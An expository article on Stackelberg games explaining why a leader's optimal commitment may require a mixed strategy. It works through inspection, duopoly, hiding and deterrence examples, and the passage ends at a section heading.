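# Why a Stackelberg leader's optimal commitment may need a mixed strategy with large support, and what that means for computing it

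## What a leader, a follower and a commitment are

A Stackelberg game models two parties who act one after the other. The leader fixes her strategy first and cannot change it. The follower sees her strategy and then does whatever is best for himself. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Computer scientists have since applied the model to security, where the leader is an agency that guards an airport or a port and the follower is an attacker who can watch the patrols before he strikes.

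An attacker can easily avoid a guard who keeps to a fixed timetable, so the agency usually does better to commit to probabilities over many patrols than to a single patrol. Leaders in many other Stackelberg games, though not all, also do better by mixing actions. The number of actions they need to mix and the amount of computation needed to find the right probabilities vary widely from game to game.

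### Games in table form

The simplest way to describe a two-player game is with a table. The rows are the leader's pure strategies, the definite actions or plans she can choose, and the columns are the follower's. S is the set of rows and T is the set of columns. Each cell holds two numbers, called payoffs, that measure how much each player likes that outcome. Payoffs already account for a player's attitude to risk, so a player facing a random outcome wants the highest expected (average) payoff.

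Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, use the example of a vendor who licenses software to a customer. The customer can comply with the licence or cheat. The vendor can inspect him, which costs her something, or leave him alone. The vendor's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. For example, the vendor might inspect with probability 0.2 and stay away with probability 0.8. The support of a mixture is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability, and the support size is the number of strategies in that set, which is two in this example. A pure strategy counts as a mixture with support size one.

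A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. If the vendor inspects with probability p, a customer who cheats expects 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, and one who complies always gets 0. The customer cheats when p is below 0.1 and complies when p is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, both are best replies.

When the two players choose at the same time, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. No cell of the vendor's table is an equilibrium. If she never inspects, he cheats; if he cheats, she would rather inspect; if she inspects, he would rather comply; and if he complies, she would rather save the cost of inspecting. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the vendor inspects with probability 0.1, the customer cheats with probability 0.2, and their expected payoffs are −2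 and 0.

### The leader's problem

If the vendor instead announces that she will inspect with probability 0.2 and holds to it, cheating would bring the customer −10 on average, so he complies. She then pays only for the inspections and gets −0.2 on average, compared with −2 in the simultaneous game.

For the general case, write x for the leader's mixture and x(s) for the probability it gives to the pure strategy s. Let a(s, t) be the leader's payoff and b(s, t) the follower's when she plays s and he plays t. The follower's best replies to x are

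BR(x) = { t in T : Σₛ x(s) b(s, t) ≥ Σₛ x(s) b(s, t′) for every t′ in T }

and the leader's problem is to

maximise Σₛ x(s) a(s, t) over all mixtures x on S and all t in BR(x).

A solution, meaning the commitment together with the follower's reply, is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) uses the same definition but also lets the follower mix. This makes no difference to the leader, because a mixture is a best reply only if every pure strategy in its support is also a best reply, and at least one of those pure strategies is as good for the leader as the whole mixture.

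The word "strong" refers to how ties are broken. In the formula, t is whichever best reply the leader prefers, which assumes that an indifferent follower does what she would like. At an inspection probability of exactly 0.1, the customer is indifferent, and the vendor gets −0.1 if he complies and −9.6 if he cheats. If she inspects slightly more often, he strictly prefers to comply, so even without the assumption she can get as close to −0.1 as she likes against any rational customer. But she could not reach it, because there is no smallest number above 0.1, and her problem would have no exact solution.

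Most games behave like this one. According to Bulinski and colleagues, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, for almost all payoff tables, a leader who loses ties can still get arbitrarily close to the best payoff she could get if ties went her way. One exception is a game in which two of the follower's strategies are always equally good for him but very different for her, so she cannot adjust her mixture to make him prefer one over the other. Assuming that ties go her way therefore almost never changes the value of the game, but a commitment exactly at a tie is still risky against a follower who makes mistakes.

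### Stackelberg's duopoly

The original application has two firms that sell the same good. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity they bring to market, and production costs nothing. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, solves this kind of game backwards, starting with the follower. If the leader makes q₁ and the follower q₂, he earns q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at

q₂ = ½(12 − q₁).

The leader can work out the follower's reply in advance. Substituting it into her profit, q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), gives ½q₁(12 − q₁), which is highest at q₁ = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

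If they choose at the same time, each one's choice has to be the best reply to the other's, which happens only when both make 4. The price is then 4 and each earns 16. When the leader can commit, it earns 2 more than this and the follower earns 7 less.

| Leader commits to | Follower makes | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
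| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The leader gains from committing to 6 because it pushes the follower to produce less. Her best response to his 3 is 4.5, so once he has settled on 3, she would like to cut back and earn 20.25. Osborne asks whether the chance to do so would make her better off. It would not, because the follower would then ignore her first announcement and in effect move first. He would produce 6, leaving her to produce 3 and earn a profit of 9.

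Could she do better still by committing to a mixture of quantities? Suppose her output is random, with mean m and variance v, and never large enough to drive the price to zero. The follower's expected profit is q₂(12 − m − q₂). Only the mean appears in it, so he replies exactly as he would to a certain output of m. Her own expected profit is her average quantity times (12 − q₂), minus the average of her squared quantity. That average square is m² + v, so she ends up with

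½m(12 − m) − v.

The leader's best commitment has a support of one, because randomising lowers her expected profit by exactly the variance of her output, compared with committing to the mean. For example, if she commits to make 4 or 8 with equal probability, her output has mean 6 and variance 4, so the follower makes 3 and she earns 18 − 4 = 14 on average. Outputs so large that the price falls to zero do not help either, since she earns nothing from them.

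Unlike the firm, the vendor has no intermediate options to choose from. A firm that wants its rival to respond to an average output of 6 can just make 6. But no single action creates a one-in-five chance of inspection, so a vendor who wants the customer to respond to that chance has to commit to a mixture of actions.

### What a commitment requires

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) requires that the leader be unable to go back on her commitment and that the follower see it before he moves. Stating an intention is not enough. The duopoly leader who says "6" but remains free to produce a different quantity has an incentive to break her word, and a follower who understands this will ignore her.

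The second condition is sensitive to small errors in observation. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes removes the first mover's advantage. The duopoly suggests why. Suppose the follower gets a slightly noisy reading of the leader's output, and both players expect her to make 6. He will attribute any other reading to noise and make 3 regardless. But then she can gain by cutting her output to 4.5, so the expectation of 6 cannot hold. However, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure-strategy equilibria. His game always has a mixed equilibrium as well, and its outcome is close to Stackelberg's when the noise is small. If the leader mixes a little, the follower no longer knows her output beforehand and has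 a reason to use his reading. Slight noise therefore need not remove the leader's advantage, although it does make the prediction less certain. The standard model avoids the issue by assuming that the follower sees the commitment perfectly.

When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower sees the probabilities but not which pure strategy the random draw will produce. Conitzer stresses that committing to a distribution is therefore different from randomising over commitments. Suppose the vendor draws lots first, inspecting with probability 0.2, and then commits openly to the result. Four times out of five the customer learns that no inspection is coming, and he cheats. The vendor's average payoff is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−1) = −8.2, whereas the same probabilities with the draw kept secret gave her −0.2. Randomising over commitments can never beat the best pure commitment, because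 its payoff is an average of the pure commitments' payoffs. Here the best pure commitment is to always inspect, which gives the vendor −1.

A leader can earn less by hiding the result of a random choice. In the duopoly, a leader who tosses a coin to choose between producing 4 and 8, and shows the follower the result, earns 16 either way. If she commits to the coin toss but hides the result, she earns 14 on average. If she commits to producing 6, she earns 18.

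A follower may learn the leader's probabilities through repeated observation, as when an attacker watches patrols for long enough to learn how often each one occurs. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to* (2006), remark that deployed software can also serve as a commitment device. A program that draws its action at random fits the model well if the follower can inspect the code and the leader cannot easily change it.

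Having to commit to a pure strategy can hurt the leader. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must announce "rock" loses. A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Conitzer shows this by taking any Nash equilibrium and having the leader commit to her part of it. Every action the follower was playing is still a best reply, so if he breaks ties in her favor, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir proved the corresponding result without assuming that ties are broken in her favor, by comparing the whole range of payoffs she might get. They also extended it to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

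### Linear programs, polynomial time and NP-hardness

Once the vendor decides that she wants the customer to comply, she can find the best commitment that achieves this by solving a linear program. A linear program maximises a linear function of some variables under linear constraints. Here, she chooses p to maximise −p, subject to 10 − 100p ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. The solution is p = 0.1, where the customer is indifferent between complying and not complying. With more pure strategies, the problem has more variables and constraints but is still a linear program.

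An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, and computer scientists generally regard a problem with such an algorithm as tractable. With exponential growth, each extra strategy might double the work, so even modest games become infeasible to solve. Trying out mixtures on a grid has this problem. For a leader with ten pure strategies and probabilities in whole percentages, Conitzer's counting formula gives more than four trillion mixtures, and even the best of these may miss the true optimum. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so any problem that one can quickly rewrite as a linear program of reasonable size is also tractable.

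NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not one can find a solution that fast. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm exists only if P equals NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances, even large ones, may still be easy.

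These terms are always relative to the size of the input, so their meaning in a Stackelberg game depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the payoff table, an algorithm may take time in proportion to the number of rows and still count as fast. But a leader who decides separately whether to open or close each of 40 checkpoints has 2⁴⁰ pure strategies. Her table has about a trillion rows, too many for anyone to write down, although a list of the checkpoints fits on one page.

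## A two-by-two game where randomising beats every pure commitment

A table with two rows and two columns is already large enough for a leader to gain by randomising. Conitzer and Sandholm use this one, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom for the leader, because it gives her 1 more whichever column the follower picks. If the two choose at the same time, she plays Top, he plays Left, and she gets 2. (Top, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium.

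If the leader can commit only to a single row, she should choose Bottom, the dominated one, because the follower then prefers Right, which gives her 3. An even mixture of the two rows is better. Both columns then give the follower an expected payoff of ½, he breaks the tie in her favour by playing Right, and she expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5.

Commitment is therefore worth 1.5 to her in total. Committing to Bottom captures 1 of this, and randomising adds the remaining 0.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same game but overstates the result by concluding that a leader who cannot randomise captures none of the gain.

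### Her payoff for each mixture

Let p be the probability that the leader plays Bottom. The follower expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so he plays Left when p is below ½ and Right when it is above. The leader expects 2 − p when the follower plays Left and 4 − p when he plays Right.

| p | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | His reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
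| 0 | 1 | 0 | Left | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Left | 1.75 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Left | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 1.5 or 3.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 3.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Right | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | 3 |

Her payoff falls steadily as p rises, except at ½, where it jumps by 2 because the follower changes columns. The optimum is exactly at the jump, and Garrido-Merchán remarks that this makes such problems delicate for numerical solvers. Suppose a program looks for the best p by making small changes that raise her payoff. If it starts at 0.3, it keeps lowering p and ends at p = 0 with a payoff of 2. If it starts at 0.8, lowering p also helps until a step goes past ½, which reduces her payoff by about 2.

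### Buying just enough persuasion

Whichever row she plays, the leader gets 2 more if the follower chooses Right. She can get him to choose Right by playing Bottom, but against either column Bottom gives her 1 less than Top. If she always plays Bottom, the follower gets 1 more from Right than from Left, when even the smallest advantage would be enough to make him choose Right.

The margin is the amount by which the follower's payoff from the intended reply exceeds his payoff from the next best one. Here it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the leader's payoff when he plays Right is 3.5 minus half the margin. The pure commitment to Bottom has a margin of 1, which lowers her payoff by 0.5 without changing his reply. By mixing, she can play Bottom only as often as needed for him to choose Right.

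How often that is depends on what the follower has at stake. Suppose that Left beats Right by g for him when she plays Top, and that Right beats Left by h when she plays Bottom. He is willing to play Right once

p ≥ g / (g + h).

In the game above, g and h are both 1. If the follower's payoff from Bottom and Right were 9 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.1 and the leader would get 3.9, while the pure commitment to Bottom would still give her 3. The same formula gives the vendor's inspection probability, 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.1.

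How much she gains from commitment also depends on how much his choice affects her payoff. Suppose she got 1.2 less in both cells of the Right column. She would still prefer Top to Bottom by 1 in either column, so the equilibrium would stay the same and give her 2. Committing to Bottom would now give her 1.8 and the even mixture 2.3, so she could gain from commitment only by randomising. If Right were worth another 0.5 less to her, she would do best to play Top and get 2. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) gives a pair of games that differ only in this way. The leader's equilibrium payoff is 3 in both, but commitment raises it to 9⅓ in one game and leaves it at 3 in the other.

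She can gain by using a strictly dominated row because he sees her mixture before choosing a column, so changing the mixture can change his choice. Dominance compares the rows with the column held fixed, which is the right comparison when her choice cannot affect his. Deleting Bottom from the table would not change simultaneous play, but it would reduce her commitment payoff from 3.5 to 2.

Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that in a two-by-two game without accidental payoff ties, a leader's optimal commitment can be a strategy that belongs to no Nash equilibrium only if one of her rows is strictly dominated. The vendor has no dominated row, and her optimal inspection probability of 0.1 is also her equilibrium probability. She gains from committing to it because the customer then always complies.

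The follower gets 1 in the equilibrium and 1 when the leader commits to Bottom, but only ½ under the even mixture, so randomising raises her payoff and lowers his. In other games the follower gains too. In the first of Leonardos and Melolidakis's two games, the payoffs, with hers listed first, are (3, 3) and (10, 1) in the top row and (1, 8) and (9, 9) in the bottom row. When she commits to playing the dominated bottom row two thirds of the time, his payoff rises from 3 to 6⅓. For two-by-two games of this kind, they showed that commitment makes the follower worse off exactly when his equilibrium payoff is more than he could guarantee himself whatever the leader does. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game he can guarantee only ½, by tossing a coin between the columns, which is less than his equilibrium payoff of 1.

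### The tie at the optimum

If the follower chose Left at p = ½, the leader would get 1.5 instead of 3.5. She can avoid this by playing Bottom slightly more often. For example, p = 0.501 gives her 3.499 without any assumption about ties. But, like the vendor, she then has no best commitment, because she can always do better by moving p closer to ½. The same problem arises if he chooses at random when indifferent. If he plays Right with probability r, she gets 1.5 + 2r at the tie, which is below 3.5 unless r is 1.

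Conitzer, who analyses the same game with the leader's payoffs lowered by 1, uses this to justify the usual assumption. If the commitment and the reply are treated as two moves of one game, subgame perfection requires each player to choose optimally at every point that play could reach. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the follower plays Right at the tie, because under any other rule the leader would have no optimal first move. The assumption therefore does not require the follower to be well disposed towards the leader.

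The even mixture still leaves the leader exposed, because the follower has another best reply that gives her 2 less. Bulinski and colleagues call an optimal commitment unstable when the follower has such a worse reply for the leader. They proved that for almost all payoff tables, the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is a straight line in p, so it is highest at an end of the range, either at a pure strategy or at a tie between his replies. Unless the line happens to be flat, a mixed optimum must therefore be at a tie, and the two tied replies would be equally good for her only by coincidence. Even a small gap between her payoffs from the two replies is unlikely. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability of a mixed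 optimum with a gap of at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W when W is large. Zero-sum games are an exception because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so replies that are equally good for him are also equally good for her.

In practice a leader would do well to give up a little payoff to make the follower strictly prefer Right. At p = 0.55 she gets 3.45, and the follower gets 0.1 less from Left than from Right.

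### Why a mixed commitment never hurts

The guarantee that a mixed commitment never pays the leader less than a Nash equilibrium rests on an average. Take an equilibrium in which she plays x\* and he plays each t with probability y\*(t), and write a(x\*, t) for her expected payoff when he replies with t. Her equilibrium payoff is

Σₜ y\*(t) a(x\*, t),

an average over replies that are all best replies to x\*. At least one of them, say t̂, gives her no less than the average. If she commits to x\* and he replies with t̂, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff, and her optimal commitment is at least as good as this one.

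The vendor's equilibrium payoff of −2, for example, is a weighted average of the −0.1 she expects when the customer complies and the −9.6 she expects when he cheats. If she commits to the same inspection probability, the customer complies and she gets −0.1.

The proof requires the follower to reply optimally but does not require x\* to be optimal for the leader, so it extends to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a cell (s, t) of the table at random and recommends s to her and t to him. When the follower hears t, he can work out xₜ, the conditional distribution of the leader's action, and he obeys because t is a best reply to it. Her payoff is the average of a(xₜ, t) over the possible recommendations. At least one recommendation gives her this average or more, and she can commit to the corresponding xₜ. Conitzer explains the result in terms of constraints.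 A correlated equilibrium must give both players a reason to obey, whereas a leader who can commit has to satisfy only the follower, so she chooses from a larger set of distributions over cells.

In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) allowed ties to go against the leader and showed that her subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs form an interval. The top, H, is her payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The bottom, L, is the payoff she can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when ties go against her. Her lowest Nash payoff is at most L, her highest is at most H, and no correlated equilibrium gives her more than H. In a later paper, they found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

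Leonardos and Melolidakis give a game in which L and H differ:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the leader plays Top with any positive probability, the follower strictly prefers Right, and she gets at most 2. If she commits to Bottom, he is indifferent, and she gets 3 if he plays Left but 1 if he plays Right. So H is 3 and L is 2. In this game, no mixture makes him strictly prefer Left, because Left is never better for him than Right.

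A tiny change to the follower's payoff of 0 from Bottom and Right would make L and H equal. If it were slightly lower, he would strictly prefer Left whenever the leader played Bottom almost all the time, and she could secure about 3. If it were slightly higher, he would always choose Right, and L and H would both be 2. In a generic game, meaning one without such coincidences among the payoffs, L and H are equal.

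### When she can commit only to a pure strategy

The guarantee fails if the leader cannot randomise. Suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors gets 1 and the loser −1. In equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third, and each has an expected payoff of 0. A leader who has to announce one action gets −1. The proof fails at its first step because x\* is a mixture, which she cannot commit to.

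If she can commit to the even mixture, each of the follower's actions earns him 0 on average, so she gets 0 again. Conitzer notes that in every two-player zero-sum game, the leader's best mixed commitment gives her exactly her equilibrium payoff. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928.

In other games a pure commitment can help, as committing to Bottom does in Conitzer and Sandholm's game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) observe in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that the best pure commitment may or may not beat an equilibrium.

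Even where a pure commitment helps, it is rarely the best available. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that if a pure commitment is optimal in a game without accidental ties, then the commitment and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose row i is optimal for the leader and column j is the follower's only best reply to it. Mixing in a very small amount of another row does not change his reply. If that other row gave her more against j, the mixture would raise her payoff, and i would not have been optimal. So i must be her best row against j. Bottom is therefore not an optimal commitment, because against Right it gives her 3 while Top gives her 4.

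So in these games a leader has to randomise to beat all her Nash payoffs. The duopoly leader beats her Nash payoff with a pure commitment to 6, but her rival can choose any quantity, so even the smallest change in her output changes his reply.

The traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, shows how large the difference can be. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, each receives that amount. Otherwise the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other by 1, and in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 2.

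A leader who commits to claiming 100 gets 97, because the follower claims 99. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated that her best commitment is to claim 100, 99 or 97 with probability one third each. The follower still claims 99, and both expect 98⅓. Against his 99, she earns 99 by claiming 99 or 97, and only 97 by claiming 100. But if she dropped 100 and chose evenly between the other two, he would do better to claim 97 or 96. As in the two-by-two game, she plays a strictly dominated strategy just often enough to get the reply she wants, though here she needs three pure strategies.

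## Games in which the leader must use every pure strategy

The leader in the traveller's dilemma mixes three of her 99 pure strategies. In some games she has to mix all her pure strategies, however many she has. The hiding game is a classic example, and the deterrence game is one built for illustration. In both she has n pure strategies and needs every one for the exact optimum. If she leaves one out, she loses very little in the hiding game but everything in the deterrence game.

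### Hiding in one of n places

The leader hides in one of n places, and the follower searches one of them. If he finds her, he gets 1 and she gets 0. Otherwise she gets 1 and he gets 0.

His best reply is to search the most likely place. If she hides there with probability M, she escapes with probability 1 − M, so she wants M to be as small as possible. The n probabilities add up to 1, so M is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when all the probabilities are equal. The uniform mixture is therefore her only optimal commitment, and it is worth 1 − 1/n.

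The same reasoning applies to a leader who uses only k of the places. One of her k probabilities is at least 1/k, so she gets at most 1 − 1/k, which she achieves by mixing the k places evenly. With ten places to choose from, her best payoffs are:

| Places used | Leader's payoff | Gain from the last place added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
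| 9 | 0.889 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.011 |

The leader needs all ten places to get 0.9, but five give her 0.8. The k-th place adds only 1/(k(k − 1)). With n places available, a leader who accepts ε less than the optimal payoff needs only 1/(ε + 1/n) places, rounded up. For a million places and ε = 0.01, that is 100 places. In other zero-sum games too, a small random sample from an optimal mixture can give nearly the optimal payoff.

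The optimal mixture uses all n of the leader's pure strategies, but finding it does not require a linear program because each strategy has probability 1/n.

*Patience of Matrix Games* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2012) gives a general test for zero-sum games that confirms the answer. Let A be the leader's square payoff matrix. Suppose A has an inverse, the entries of the inverse have a nonzero sum, and dividing each of its row sums and column sums by that total gives only positive numbers. Then the scaled column sums are the leader's only optimal mixture, the scaled row sums are the follower's, and the value of the game is 1 divided by the total. In the hiding game, A has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so every row and column of the inverse adds up to 1/(n − 1), and the total is n/(n − 1). Each probability is then 1/n, and the value is 1 − 1/n.

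A zero-sum game is completely mixed if every optimal strategy gives positive probability to every pure strategy (*Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games*, 2017). In papers from 1945 and 1995, Kaplansky gave exact conditions for zero-sum games to have completely mixed equilibria, according to *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* (2024).

In an n-by-n game, some of the necessary probabilities can be far smaller than 1/n. Hansen and colleagues constructed games with payoffs of only 0 and 1 whose unique optimal strategy gives one pure strategy a positive probability that shrinks faster than exponentially as n grows. The exact optimum can therefore require a pure strategy that the player almost never uses.

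### Places that are not alike

Suppose that some places are harder to search than others, and that searching place i finds a leader hiding there with probability qᵢ. If she hides there with probability x(i), the search succeeds with probability x(i)qᵢ. Her best mixture makes this product the same for every place, so x(i) is proportional to 1/qᵢ. With three places and detection probabilities of 1, ½ and ½, she hides in them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and escapes with probability 0.8. She needs even the first place, where a search always finds her if she is there, because without it she would escape with probability 0.75.

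In a more complex version, the follower opens boxes one after another until he finds what the leader has hidden, and she wants to maximize the cost of his search. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) defines an "equalizing strategy" for her, in which the probability of box j is proportional to tⱼ/qⱼ, where tⱼ is the cost of opening it. This strategy makes him indifferent about which box to open first, but it is not always optimal because the search continues after the first box. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) reports that every optimal hiding strategy still gives each box a positive probability, and derives a lower bound on each probability.

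The leader may leave a place out of her mix if she gains too little there even when the follower does not find her. Suppose that escaping is worth 1 to her in two of three places but only w in the third, that being found is worth 0, and that he wants to keep her payoff as low as possible. If she chooses each of the two good places with probability ½, she gets ½. If she moves a small probability ε to the third place, taken equally from the other two, he still searches one of the good places, and she gets (1 − ε)/2 + εw. This is an improvement only if w is above ½, so when w is below ½, her optimal support contains only the two good places.

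### When the searcher commits

*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) describes a game in which one player, the searcher, tries to match the other's choice of place. If the searcher is the leader, she can find the follower with probability 1/n by searching all n places with equal probability. If she never searches one of them, he hides there and she gets 0.

The leader loses her whole payoff, but with ten places that payoff was only 0.1. In any zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a leader with n pure strategies can stop using her least likely one and reduce the payoff she can guarantee by at most 1/n. That strategy has probability at most 1/n, so moving its probability to another strategy changes her expected payoff against each reply by at most 1/n.

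The bound depends on the scale of the payoffs. In *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games*, Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2024) constructed zero-sum games in which every extra pure strategy doubles what the leader can get. Her strategies form groups of two, three, four and so on. Each larger group carries twice the bonus of the one before, but it also exposes her to a game in which the follower guesses which strategy she will play. Within a group of i strategies, she wins r if he guesses wrong and loses (i − 1)r if he guesses right. This guessing game is fair if she plays all i strategies evenly, but r is so much larger than the bonuses that she would lose more than the bonus by leaving one out. Each extra strategy therefore adds more than the one before, whereas each extra hiding place adds less.

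For one omission among many to cost a large part of the whole range of payoffs, the players' interests must not be exactly opposed.

### A deterrence game

An auditor, who is the leader, has time to check one of n accounts. An employee can stay honest or steal from one of them. If he stays honest, the auditor gets 1 and he gets 0. If he steals from account j, the auditor gets 0 whether or not she catches him. The employee gets −(2n − 1) if she is checking account j and 1 if she is checking another account.

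If she checks account j with probability x(j), temptation j gives him on average

(1 − x(j)) − (2n − 1)x(j) = 1 − 2n·x(j).

Abstaining is a best reply only if none of these amounts is positive, which requires x(j) ≥ 1/(2n) for every account. This is the threshold g/(g + h) from the two-by-two game, with a gain g of 1 and a penalty h of 2n − 1, applied here to each of the n accounts. The n minimum probabilities add up to ½, so she can meet them all, divide the other half as she likes, and get a payoff of 1.

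If the leader never checks account j, the follower can steal from it and get 1 for certain, which is the most he can ever get. The leader then gets 0. A leader who mixes n − 1 strategies therefore does no better than one who commits to a single pure strategy.

With four accounts, the penalty is 7 and the table is:

| | Abstain | Take 1 | Take 2 | Take 3 | Take 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check 1** | 1, 0 | 0, −7 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
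| **Check 2** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −7 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Check 3** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −7 | 0, 1 |
| **Check 4** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −7 |

Temptation j is worth 1 − 8x(j) to him, so she must check each account with probability at least 1/8. Six possible commitments have these results:

| Probabilities of checking 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the four temptations are worth to him | His reply | Leader's payoff |
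|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | −7, 1, 1, 1 | take 2, 3 or 4 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | −3, −3, 1, 1 | take 3 or 4 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | −1.67, −1.67, −1.67, 1 | take 4 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −2.2, −1.4, −0.6, 0.2 | take 4 | 0 |
| 5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | −4, 0, 0, 0 | abstain, if ties go her way | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | abstain | 1 |

The mixture 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 uses all four strategies but fails because 0.1 is below the minimum of 0.125. The even mixture is the safest choice because it makes each temptation worth −1 to the follower, a margin of 1, and no other mixture has a larger margin.

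The leader's payoff depends only on what the follower does, so in the simultaneous game she is indifferent between all her strategies. In one equilibrium, she mixes evenly and he abstains, which gives her 1. In another, she checks account 1 and he steals from account 2, which gives her 0. By committing, she can guarantee herself the payoff of 1.

Unlike the hiding game, the deterrence game has many optimal commitments, because the leader gets exactly 1 from every strategy when the follower abstains. This makes it one of the rare exceptions to the uniqueness result of Bulinski and colleagues. If checking account 1 gave her slightly more than 1 when he abstained, her only optimal commitment would still use all four strategies, with probabilities 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. He would then be indifferent between abstaining and three of the temptations.

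The mixtures that deter him make up 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of all her mixtures, which is 1/8 with four accounts and 1/512 with ten. With ten accounts, a leader who knew nothing about the follower's payoffs and tried mixtures at random would need 512 attempts on average, although the even mixture is an obvious first guess and would work at once. In other games there is no obvious first guess. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini et al., 2024) studies leaders who learn only by committing and watching the reply. It cites a proof that in the worst case the number of trials must grow exponentially with the number of the leader's strategies or the number of the follower's.

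### Why an omission costs so much more

In the hiding game, if the leader never uses one of the places, the follower gains only because she is more likely to be in each of the others. With ten places, dropping one raises the probability of each of the others from 1/10 to 1/9, so she loses only that small difference.

In the deterrence game, each of the leader's strategies blocks a temptation that no other strategy blocks. If she drops one, the follower can take the corresponding temptation at no risk, however well she guards against the others. She then loses her entire payoff, even though he gains only 1, which is small compared with the penalties.

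If one check covered several accounts, the leader could use fewer strategies. Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria uses a related zero-sum game in which the leader picks one of the available three-element sets and the follower tries to pick an element outside it. With n elements, any optimal mixture needs at least n/3 sets. Finding an optimal mixture with the smallest possible support is NP-hard, because it would reveal whether some of the available sets cover every element exactly once.

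An inspector who has to spread her inspections over time faces a similar problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Michael Maschler's analysis of inspectors who can commit to a mixed strategy. In the smallest case, the inspector has one inspection to use in two periods, and an inspectee wants to commit one violation. If she misses it, he gains 1 and she loses 1. If she catches it, he loses, say, 8. If she always inspects in the same period, he violates in the other, and she gets −1.

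Suppose instead that she inspects in the first period with probability 0.1 and otherwise in the second. If he violates in the first period, he expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If he waits, he can violate safely in the second period whenever she has already used her inspection, so he again expects 0.1. Ties are broken in her favor, so he waits, and she expects −0.1. If she used only one of her two schedules, her expected loss would be ten times as large. In the general version, with more periods and inspections, he acts legally as long as she has inspections left.

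### The penalties have to grow

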